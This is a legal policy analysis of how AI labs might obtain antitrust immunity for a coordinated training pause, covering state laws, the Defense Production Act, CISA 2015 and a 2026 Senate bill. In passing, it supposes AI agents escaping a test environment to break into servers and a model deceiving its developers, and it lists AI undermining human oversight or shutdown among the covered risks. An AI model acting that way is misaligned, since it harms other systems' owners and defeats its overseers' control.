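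In Illinois, developers send risk summaries to the state's emergency management agency and report serious incidents to both the agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The state's main innovation is a yearly audit, which Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, describes as a check on whether the developer follows its own framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the agency and the attorney general receive the report. The audit might give useful background to an official considering a pause, but a 60-day pause could begin and end between two audits.

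No official can approve, veto or shorten an agreement between labs under New York's law, and the same appears to be true in California and Illinois. New York would probably need the fewest changes. Its Department of Financial Services already regulates insurers, so it has experience with proposals from companies that have money at stake. The department's AI office can charge large developers for its costs, keep their reports confidential and ask for additional information by regulation. The legislature would still have to add the delay clause, a power to demand raw test data and compute logs, and a duty to approve, change or reject each pause in writing.

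### Why an auditor's report is not a state decision

A state might want to leave the supervision to outside evaluators, who already know more about frontier models than most officials do, but the evaluators have no authority over the labs. Amodei has compared the evaluators he wants to place inside labs to bank supervisors, who have similar access but more power. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change what it does, while an embedded evaluator works for a private organisation that the lab has let in. If the evaluator disapproves of a pause, she can say so in a report, but the labs can ignore it.

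California's new laws keep the state's role separate from the auditor's. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to hire one, and it says that the chapter is not a state endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A federal judge is therefore unlikely to treat a good audit as the state's approval of a restraint of trade.

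The agency may not see the findings. The approved organisations must report to it each year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but the statute does not require them to hand over their results on particular models. AB 1405 will make auditors register before they carry out audits that state law requires, and they must give their reports to the companies they audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate auditors for misconduct. California will therefore supervise the auditors who examine the labs, but nobody in the state government will have to decide whether a lab should stop training.

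SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The groups will advise on standards and auditing criteria, which carries fairly little antitrust risk. But the statute gives participants no immunity, and the state's invitation would not protect them if they started comparing release dates.

An auditor can still do much of the work that supervision requires. In Version B, the auditor could rerun the cyberattack test, check whether Birch's and Cedar's models share the flaw, and estimate how long the repairs would take. The FTC's staff let a supervisor rely on material that someone else has properly gathered. The official then has to consider questions the auditor was not asked, such as how much the delay would cost customers and whether one lab could fix the problem without the other two stopping. The official should also explain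 in the order why they accepted the auditor's findings, particularly if the labs paid for them. SB 813 allows auditors to accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

If a legislature made approval automatic whenever an approved auditor certified a failure, approval would be quick, but the official would have nothing to decide. The state could make more of the decision itself by writing the test, the pass mark and the length of the pause into the statute. But if the labs could choose the auditor or rewrite the test, the statute would have the same weakness as New York's liquor markup.

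### Ride-hailing drivers as a test of immunity by statute

California has tried to grant state-action immunity in another industry. AB 1340, which the governor signed on 3 October 2025, lets ride-hailing drivers bargain together over pay and conditions with companies such as Uber and Lyft. Without immunity, an agreement among the drivers on pay would be price fixing, as in the 2018 Seattle case.

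According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025), the bill declares a state policy of promoting bargaining rights and says the legislature intends the state-action exemption to apply to drivers and their representatives. The state's Public Employment Relations Board runs the system. It identifies the companies that together provide 95 per cent of rides, and it can certify a drivers' organisation supported by 30 per cent of active drivers, though it must sometimes hold an election first. The organisation then negotiates one agreement covering all of those companies, which may bargain through a joint committee. If the talks fail, the law provides for mediation and arbitration.

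The antitrust firm Bona Law thinks the immunity will fail. Its *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?* (2025) argues that a state can replace competition with regulation but, as the Supreme Court warned in *Parker*, can't simply exempt private companies from the Sherman Act. The firm adds that nothing in the law requires the board to consider whether the agreed pay serves a state policy, so the board supervises the procedure but not the substance.

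The argument about supervision is more serious. AB 1340 sets up a bargaining system run by a public board, rather than just declaring price fixing lawful. It also deals directly with drivers' pay, which the Washington statutes in the Seattle case did not. Whether the board supervises actively depends on what it does with a finished agreement. The firm's article says that the board will "approve final agreements" but also calls its authority procedural. The board resembles the office in Version B if it can reject a pay scale because it is bad for the public, but it is closer to Version A with a formal approval step added if it only checks that the right people signed and voted.

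Gott (2025), in *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?*, a sequel from the same firm, argues that courts may also strike down AB 1340 itself under *Rice v. Norman Williams* because it authorises price fixing, unless state-action immunity saves it. An AI pause statute would face the same risk, since a court might treat an agreement to stop training as illegal per se. If a court struck down the statute, the labs would lose both the case about the first pause and the legal basis for any later one.

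No court appears to have ruled on AB 1340's immunity. Uber and Lyft, the obvious challengers, are unlikely to sue soon because they supported the bill as part of a deal that also reduced their insurance obligations. A rider who paid higher fares might sue once there is an agreement. For AI labs, the judge's reasons would matter more than who wins. If AB 1340 fails because the board never examines pay, a legislature can avoid that mistake by telling its AI office to examine the pause. A ruling that private bargaining can never carry out state policy would threaten Version B too, but it would be hard to reconcile with *Southern Motor Carriers*, the case about joint trucking rates.

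### Effects outside the state

Alder has customers all over the country, and its data centres may be in several states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly. In *Parker*, the Supreme Court held that California's raisin programme did not violate this rule, even though most of the crop was shipped out of the state.

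*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gives states more recent support. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from elsewhere, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge and rejected the idea that large effects in other states make a law almost automatically invalid. However, the justices disagreed about when judges may weigh the burdens on other states against a law's local benefits.

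A pause order would fit this reasoning fairly well if it treated every lab alike, but not if it made only out-of-state labs stop. However, the pork law governed sales inside California, while a pause order from California might cover a training run in Texas. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an older case about a law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. A lab that directs its training from San Francisco has a connection, and in Version B the order only permits what the labs have volunteered to do. To be safe, the office could limit its approval to training that takes place in the state or that staff there direct. New York's act similarly applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

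The labs should also expect a plaintiff to argue that *Parker* differs from an AI case because of federal policy. The Court in *Parker* noted that federal farm policy supported programmes like California's, whereas the Trump administration opposes state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't remove immunity that the courts recognise, but the labs could not claim that the federal government was cooperating with the state.

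Other states present a more practical problem because state-action immunity is an interpretation of federal antitrust law. Ohio's attorney general, for example, could sue the labs under Ohio's own statute. Some state laws are more generous to plaintiffs than the Sherman Act. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed states to let indirect buyers recover damages, which federal law generally does not. Many state courts follow federal precedents when interpreting their own antitrust statutes, which may help the labs. But an Ohio judge could accept that California's supervision protects the labs under federal law and still see no reason why California should decide what Ohio's customers may buy.

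The three frontier AI laws are similar enough to have created a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). One state's requirements can affect what labs do nationally because a lab that must publish a safety framework for New York may as well publish it for everyone. But a lab with one state's approval for a pause still has to obey other states' antitrust laws. Alder, Birch and Cedar could ask several states for matching orders, but they could still be liable under the antitrust laws of any state that refused.

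### A federal law on frontier AI

Congress could also bar states from regulating the subject. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

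That wording might have left a law on voluntary pauses intact, because the delay clause obliges nobody to do anything and a pause is neither a disclosure nor an audit. The supervision would have been more vulnerable, since an office that demanded test data and hired an auditor to check them would be working in two of the three areas. The state could answer that labs accept these conditions only if they want immunity, but a court might still treat the conditions as obligations.

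On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws that are more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text was not public at the end of the month. Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so her version may have better prospects in the new Congress, although it would have to start again there if it did not pass before January.

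A federal floor would probably help a state that wants to supervise pauses, but it is unclear whether the delay clause would count as "protective". The clause protects the public from dangerous models but weakens customers' protection from agreements between their suppliers. The labs would want the federal text to say that a state may approve safety agreements between developers, so that no judge has to choose between the two kinds of protection.

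### The European car emissions case

An American state's approval does not bind foreign competition authorities. The European Commission can act against an agreement made abroad if companies carry it out in the European Union, and it can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The labs sell their models in Europe, so a pause in California would delay products there too.

The closest European precedent is the emissions case that Clubic cites as a warning to AI labs. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets a car use more fluid between refills and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed this technology for more than five years, coordinated on tank sizes, and let one another know that they would not clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the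 Commission imposed fines of €875 million, but Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

The Commission punished the carmakers, even though they had not fixed prices or divided up customers, because European law also forbids competitors to limit "technical development". A promise to stop training large models does that almost by definition. The labs could reply that they would be holding back a product that needs safeguards, while the carmakers held back a safeguard itself. They could make this argument under the European exemption for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than they need to and leave enough competition in the market. In the car case the Commission also told the companies which forms of cooperation were acceptable, such as a common design for the tank's refill opening.

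The labs would have to prove that their pause met those conditions. They could cite the findings about the failed test in the state's order as evidence, but the order itself would be a weak defence. European courts excuse companies mainly when a law leaves them no choice, and the order in Version B only gives Alder, Birch and Cedar permission to stop. It is also unclear whether the courts would extend that excuse to an American law.

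## Federal approval and the statutes that grant immunity

Labs that want one approval of a pause for the whole country would naturally seek it from a federal official, but that approval would protect them less than a state official's unless a federal statute attaches immunity to it. Congress has not passed such a statute for AI agreements, though a Korean War-era statute might cover some of them.

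### Why *Parker* stops at the states

The Global Antitrust Institute (2018), a research centre at George Mason University, explains that the *Parker* doctrine protects the sovereignty of the states. A federal agency has no such sovereignty, since its powers come from Congress, and it can't use them to set aside a law Congress passed.

Alder, Birch and Cedar would have no state-action immunity for their pause even if a federal AI office reviewed it as thoroughly as the state office did in Version B.

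Congress can give a federal agency's decision the power to confer antitrust immunity, as it has for airline alliances that the Department of Transportation approves, but companies then have to obtain that decision. In *United States v. Borden* (1939), Chicago milk distributors accused of fixing prices pointed to a statute that let the Secretary of Agriculture make marketing agreements with the industry and exempted those agreements from antitrust law. The Supreme Court refused to dismiss the charges because the Secretary had made no agreement that covered the distributors' conduct, and his power to make one did not itself give them immunity.

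### Officials who know and approve

*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) shows that informal approval by federal officials does not confer antitrust immunity. In the mid-1930s, independent refiners in the American interior produced more gasoline than they could store, and they sold the surplus cheaply. The major oil companies arranged that each would choose one or more independents as "dancing partners" and buy their surplus. This kept cheap gasoline off the market and supported prices.

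The companies argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. Stabilising prices was government policy at the time, and the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 had granted antitrust immunity to industry codes that the President approved. But the companies never obtained that approval for their purchases. The Supreme Court held that even if officials had known of the purchases and "winked at them or tacitly approved them", the companies had no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. The Court added that even a formal approval would have lapsed when the act ended in June 1935.

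President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is only 308 words long (KSL, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*). The companies promise to control what their models do, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. They also promise to meet and "establish standards and best practices".

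The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. None of the quoted passages mentions antitrust law, competition or immunity, or commits anyone to slowing down. One makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which suggests that each company would make its own decisions.

Trump described the accord as "morally binding". A president's signature is better evidence of approval than an official's tacit approval, but Congress has given no president a general power to waive the Sherman Act by signing a statement. The accord therefore leaves the labs' antitrust position largely unchanged. They need no immunity for the controls and audits, since each company arranges its own. Meetings about best practices carry the usual risks of joint standard-setting. If the six companies agreed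 at a meeting that nobody would release a new model before January, they could not defend the agreement by citing the accord.

Government review is also limited. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but even close oversight would not confer antitrust immunity that Congress has not authorised.

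The accord might still make a federal prosecution less likely, because the Justice Department would be attacking cooperation that the President had praised. Defendants can also sometimes avoid a criminal conviction by showing that officials told them their conduct was legal. This argument would not help the labs much, since a promise to meet about safety standards is not an assurance that a joint delay would be lawful. Even such an assurance would not bind the subscribers in *Buist*.

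Companies have a stronger claim to immunity when a federal agency directs their conduct. In *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000), the National Science Foundation had instructed Network Solutions, which registered internet addresses, not to add new address endings to existing ones such as .com. A rival that wanted to offer new endings sued. The Second Circuit granted immunity because the company was following its contract with the agency and the government's policy. A lab might use this precedent if a government contract required it to stop a training run, but the precedent would not help three labs that designed their own pause and then asked an official to endorse it.

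### Implied immunity

Congress sometimes regulates an industry closely without mentioning antitrust law. If the regulation and antitrust law conflict, a court may conclude that Congress meant the regulation to prevail. Lawyers call this implied immunity. At a session of the Department of Justice's *Public Roundtable Discussion Series on Regulation & Antitrust Law* (2018), Roger Alford, then a senior official in the antitrust division, said such immunities were "especially disfavored", and nobody on the panel objected.

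One panellist, the lawyer John Roberti, gave an example of a conflict between securities regulation and antitrust law. An analyst asks a company's finance chief about prices in the next quarter. Securities regulators would want the finance chief to disclose the company's plans, but an antitrust lawyer would worry that competitors were listening.

The leading cases all come from the securities industry, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer, Harold Silver, and refused to tell him why. Competitors that jointly cut someone off would ordinarily violate the Sherman Act. The exchange replied that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to regulate its members.

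The Supreme Court said it would infer an antitrust exemption only where the securities statute needed one to work, and then only "to the minimum extent necessary". Silver won because the exchange could still have regulated its members while telling him the charges and letting him answer them, and because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision about him.

*Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) reached the opposite result, although the exchange's members had openly fixed the commissions they charged investors. Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates, and the SEC had studied them for years before ending fixed rates in 1975. The Supreme Court granted immunity because an antitrust judge who banned fixed rates would have taken away the SEC's power to permit them.

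In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of abusing their control over popular new share issues. The banks had allegedly agreed to sell those shares only to customers who paid inflated commissions or promised to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court asked whether securities law and antitrust law were clearly incompatible. The Global Antitrust Institute lists the four factors it considered:

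- the regulator has legal authority to supervise the conduct
- the regulator uses that authority
- applying both bodies of law could produce conflicting guidance, duties or standards
- the conduct lies squarely within the area that Congress wanted the regulator to oversee

In *Credit Suisse v. Billing*, the only dispute was whether antitrust law conflicted with securities law. Banks may lawfully work together to sell new shares, and they need to talk to investors about demand. These discussions are hard to distinguish from illegal ones, and the Court feared that antitrust judges and juries around the country would reach inconsistent results, leading banks to avoid lawful conduct as well. The Court granted immunity even though it assumed that the SEC disapproved of what the banks had allegedly done. Under *Parker* and *Midcal*, by contrast, a company is immune only if a state official has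 approved its conduct.

Lawyers disagree about whether *Credit Suisse* made implied immunity easier to obtain. At the roundtable, Daniel Haar suggested that older cases had required it to be nearly impossible to obey both laws, while under *Credit Suisse* conflicting guidance seemed to be enough. George Slover, a former Judiciary Committee staff member, thought the Court had applied the old standard strictly. The difference could matter to labs, because a regulator might encourage them to coordinate without ordering them to.

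### What an AI regulator would need

Neither a general duty to promote AI safety nor a rule requiring labs to report incidents would probably create a conflict with antitrust law. Alder can report a failed test without agreeing with Birch to stop work. Labs would have a much better case for immunity if Congress let a federal agency approve joint limits on training and the agency regularly did so. If the agency approved a 60-day pause and a jury then found the same pause to be an illegal output restriction, the jury would contradict the agency as directly as a ban on fixed commissions would have contradicted the SEC in *Gordon*.

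The Global Antitrust Institute explains implied immunity as a comparison of costs and benefits. Antitrust enforcement adds least to regulation when judges are likely to mistake good conduct for bad, and most against cartels, which judges can identify more reliably. This reasoning is a problem for a pause, which on paper looks much like a cartel's agreement to produce less. *Gordon* suggests that a regulator with specific authority can overcome the problem.

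Congress can rule out implied immunity with a savings clause, a provision that leaves antitrust law in force, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted that the clause preserved antitrust claims, but the plaintiff lost because breaching the act's duty to share a network did not by itself violate antitrust law. If Congress put a similar clause in an AI statute, labs could not plausibly argue that the statute implied immunity.

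No federal agency now has the authority over AI labs that the SEC had over brokers' commissions. Even if Congress gave an agency that authority, labs relying on implied immunity would find out whether they had it only after someone sued them. With an express exemption, they would know beforehand which approval they need.

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Congress wrote an express exemption into the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct industry toward the needs of national defence. Most of the act's powers were due to expire in September 2025, but Congress had made the antitrust protection permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. Section 708, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, sets out the procedure:

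1. The President finds that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" and consults industry about a voluntary agreement. He can delegate this to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. The official must first consult the Attorney General and the FTC, at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's permission to go ahead.
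2. The official issues rules for making and carrying out such agreements. The Attorney General must approve the rules, and the official must publish them at least 30 days before they take effect.
3. Companies negotiate at meetings that the official or a delegate chairs, with representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC in the room. The public gets seven days' notice and may attend, unless the discussion involves protected matters such as classified information or trade secrets. A verbatim transcript goes to both antitrust agencies.
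4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must also find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one could reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. While the agreement is in force, the companies keep records that the agencies can inspect, and a federal employee attends every meeting. The Attorney General or the official can change or end the agreement at any time. Immunity then ends for whatever the companies do afterwards.
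6. The agreement expires after five years unless both officials repeat their findings.

Section 708 is stricter than the state route. Under *Southern Motor Carriers*, a state can protect a restraint without proving in federal court that it was necessary. Section 708 requires the Attorney General to look for a less restrictive alternative before the agreement begins. Alder, Birch and Cedar would have to explain, for example, why each could not simply pause when its own model failed. Participants must also be reasonably representative of the industry, which might be difficult if smaller developers stayed out.

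The labs cannot start an agreement themselves, because the defence covers only agreements that the President initiates. They can, however, ask an agency to sponsor one, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* advises companies to do. The article found no report of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement, probably because agencies agree on the structure before the final decision. The lack of reported rejections could mean that the review improves proposals early, or that refusal is rare once the President wants an agreement.

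In return for these controls, companies get a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal law and "any similar law of any State". The defence would protect the labs against a suit by Ohio's attorney general, which an approval from California could not stop. It also covers the negotiations that lead to the agreement, so a lab would not be liable merely for discussing a pause at an official meeting.

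The companies have to prove that they followed the rules and stayed within the agreement's terms. They must also show that the government "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. Congress added this condition in 1991, when it rewrote a defence that had depended partly on the companies' good faith. The section does not define active supervision, and Mondaq reports that no published court decision explains the limits of the defence. By 1991, *Midcal* and *Patrick* had already given the phrase a meaning in state cases, so judges would probably start there. If they did, a federal employee's silent attendance at every meeting would be weak evidence of active supervision.

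A plaintiff can defeat the defence by showing that a company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". If Birch's executives had written messages about using the pause to stop a smaller rival from catching up, a plaintiff could use them as strong evidence of that purpose, even if the labs had followed every procedure.

### The pandemic agreement of 2020

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals ran short of masks, gowns and other supplies. President Trump delegated his authority to the health and homeland security departments on 27 March 2020. FEMA, part of the homeland security department, held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. It let makers and distributors of medical supplies work together under federal direction to increase production and send goods where they were most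 needed.

The agreement was general, and the details came in plans of action. These plans explain how participants will carry out an agreement, and they need the same written findings. FEMA completed the first plan, on protective equipment, in December 2020, and others on products such as drugs and test kits followed the next year.

Nearly five months therefore passed between the delegation and the agreement, and almost four more before the first plan. Medical distributors could not wait that long. In early April the Justice Department gave five of them a business review letter stating that it did not intend to challenge their work with FEMA. The letter could not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

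At that speed, if Alder's model failed its test on 1 March, Alder, Birch and Cedar would not get permission to pause until late July. The 90-day pause they wanted would have ended in May. The government would have to approve the agreement before any failure, together with a plan that named the test, the models and the longest permitted pause. An official could then decide on the day of a failure whether to let the pause begin. If the labs needed an entirely new plan, the Attorney General would have to make new findings first.

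Section 708 has a shortcut for emergencies. If an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the President can personally determine that an agreement is necessary. His officials can then skip the early consultation with the antitrust agencies, and the President can publish the rule and meeting notice as soon as practicable. The written findings are still required. The shortcut might be available after AI agents shut down part of the power grid, but not after a failed laboratory test that damaged nothing.

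### Does a pause fit the statute?

The section's title still refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply", and the government has mostly used it for those purposes. The FTC describes these agreements as a way to solve "production and distribution problems" that impair defence preparedness, and gives the example of making ships available to the military. The Trump administration has used the section to help nuclear fuel companies build capacity and, since a presidential determination of 11 June 2026, to let munitions makers prepare agreements on shortages. In each case the government wanted more of the product or more reliable delivery, whereas a pause would delay the product.

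The operative text is broader than the title. Until 2009, an agreement had to serve defence through preparedness programmes and greater productive capacity. Congress then replaced that wording with "to help provide for the national defense", and the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president could find that models capable of autonomous cyberattacks threaten power and water systems, and that developers need time to repair their safeguards. This reading is reasonable, especially for a short pause on models that have failed a specific test.

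A plaintiff would answer that Congress did not authorise competitors to stop producing by deleting some words about production from a supply statute. Judges would decide the question for themselves, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. Joint testing and threat reports to protect infrastructure would fit section 708 better than a pause would. A general slowdown to give society time to adapt would fit badly, because its connection to defence is much weaker.

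In 2023 President Biden used another part of the act, its information-gathering powers, to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests. Trump repealed Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Only a president can initiate an agreement under section 708, and Trump has dismissed the labs' fears as a hoax, so this route is presumably closed for now, even if the text permits it.

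### An exemption without approval

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 instead exempts a category of conduct in advance, so companies don't need an official's permission each time. Private entities may exchange defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as the method an attacker used to defeat a security control. They may also help each other prevent or investigate an attack. The exemption applies only if they act for a cybersecurity purpose.

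*President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (Perkins Coie, 2025) describes the act as exempting private entities from antitrust liability for sharing cybersecurity information with each other. The exemption also covers comparable state antitrust laws. The antitrust agencies' 2014 policy statement had only reassured companies about such sharing, while the act binds courts and private plaintiffs.

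Congress limited the exemption by subject instead of appointing a supervisor. The act does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts. It also does not permit companies to exchange prices, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A company that includes its release schedule in a threat report therefore cannot rely on the act to protect the schedule.

Many AI incidents would qualify. For example, if Alder's agents escape a test environment and break into another company's servers, Alder can tell Birch how they did it. The act would be less useful if a model deceived its developers in a test without threatening any computer system, or explained to a user how to make a pathogen. Distillation is a borderline case because the act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A lab would want evidence of something more, such as stolen credentials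 or an attempt to defeat access controls. The act does not cover a pause, because an agreement to stop training is not an exchange of threat information.

The act has also become an unreliable basis for long-term planning. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again briefly before Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, which applied retroactively to the original expiry date and ran to the end of September, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

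The act was therefore in force in November 2026 but due to expire within weeks. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Business groups say a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software vulnerabilities.

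Congress could write a similar category exemption for AI safety information. It would suit incident reports, because companies need to send them quickly and a technical warning seldom harms customers. A category exemption for pauses would be much riskier. The labs would decide for themselves when the danger was serious enough to stop competing, and customers could challenge a pause only by proving it fell outside the statute.

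### The routes compared

The table compares the federal and state routes as they would apply to AI labs. It includes the National Cooperative Research and Production Act because labs can use it now, although it limits damages instead of granting immunity.

| Route | Conduct covered | Who approves | Continuing review | Who is barred from suing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action immunity | Restraints that a clear state policy covers, which could include a pause | State officials, under a policy that the legislature has set | Active state supervision | Everyone with a federal antitrust claim, but not those suing under another state's law |
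| White House accord | Each company's own controls and audits, and meetings on standards | The President signed it, but without power to grant immunity | An overseer without statutory powers over antitrust | Nobody |
| Implied immunity | Conduct where federal regulation clearly conflicts with antitrust law | No approval needed, but a court must find the conflict | The regulator must have authority over the conduct and use it | Everyone with an antitrust claim that conflicts with the regulation |
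| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Voluntary agreements for national defence; a pause is arguable | The President or a delegate, and the Attorney General after consulting the FTC | Active federal supervision, with new findings every five years | Everyone with a claim under federal or similar state antitrust law, if the labs prove the defence |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Exchanges of cyber threat information and help against attacks, but no pause | Nobody | None for individual exchanges; Congress must keep renewing the act | Everyone with a claim under federal or comparable state antitrust law over a covered exchange |
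| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and some standard-setting, but probably no pause | Nobody; the parties notify the Justice Department and the FTC | None required | Nobody, but private plaintiffs recover only actual damages |

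## Current proposals for AI safety coordination

Section 708 is the only existing federal exemption that might cover a pause, and only a president can start that process. The main proposal in Congress would let labs agree on a pause after writing to the Justice Department, without needing its approval. Other proposals would lower the cost of losing a lawsuit, or clarify the law for less ambitious forms of cooperation.

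### The Schiff and Banks exemption

In June 2026 Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding an antitrust exemption for AI security work to the House's annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 13 July Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill (SA 6561; Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later the two senators introduced a revised text as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House.

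All these texts were written before Amodei's September essay, so they are not responses to his request for a waiver. The sponsors were mainly concerned about distillation. Senator Schiff's office says in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Senator Banks's office (2026) calls the bill a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences.

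The bill goes further than this description suggests. It protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, and it also protects agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. This language covers a coordinated pause. The covered risks are that an AI system could:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft, distillation or other means, in a way that significantly threatens national security
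- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee it or shut it down
- improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

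According to a Just Security article by people who helped develop the bill, it covers delays as well as information because Chinese companies need access to only one of several comparable American models to copy its abilities. A lab that limits its own release therefore achieves little unless its rivals do the same. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between four and six months.

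The article's other example is government testing. An executive order asks, but does not require, labs to give the government 30 days with a new frontier model before release. Suppose three labs would each prefer to allow 90 days. A lab that released after 30 days would gain 60 days on the others, so each might want its rivals to promise to wait 90 days before it does the same. That promise could be an unlawful output restriction.

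### How the exemption would work

Suppose Alder's model fails its cyberattack test on 1 March. Under the separate bill, Alder, Birch and Cedar could send the head of the antitrust division a notice that morning and stop training that afternoon. The notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the pause, but the bill sets no waiting period and the department would not need to reply. The labs would avoid the three-week gap in Version B.

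The labs would still have to defend the pause if someone sued. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. Any other purposes could account for only an insubstantial part of their conduct. A message from a Birch executive welcoming the chance to catch up with Alder could badly damage their defence, even if Alder's model was dangerous. Labs would also need internal controls on how their staff use information from rivals.

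This test concerns the labs' motives, not whether the pause was necessary. If the labs sincerely wanted to reduce a covered risk, a two-year pause could qualify even if two months would have been enough. The bill sets no maximum length for a pause and has no expiry date.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a pause that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the labs failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the pause was likely to increase the covered risks overall, as a long American pause might if it let a Chinese lab take the lead. Harm to customers would not be a ground for stopping a pause that otherwise qualifies for the exemption. The Attorney General would have to persuade a judge, whereas an official supervising the labs could reject or shorten the pause directly.

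Latta's amendment would give the agencies more power. Labs would have to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC, and would lose their immunity if either found that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". This comes close to a veto, although the agencies would not have to review every notice. The amendment does not specify whether a finding would also remove immunity for past conduct. If it would, labs could not safely rely on the immunity during a pause.

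Representative Whitesides's office says the bill has "strict guardrails", and Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely. The requirement to prove an exclusive purpose is strict, but most of the safeguards work only if somebody challenges the pause. Customers might not know there was anything to challenge, because the bill keeps the notices confidential and lets the department use them only to seek an injunction. Section 708, by contrast, requires public notice of meetings.

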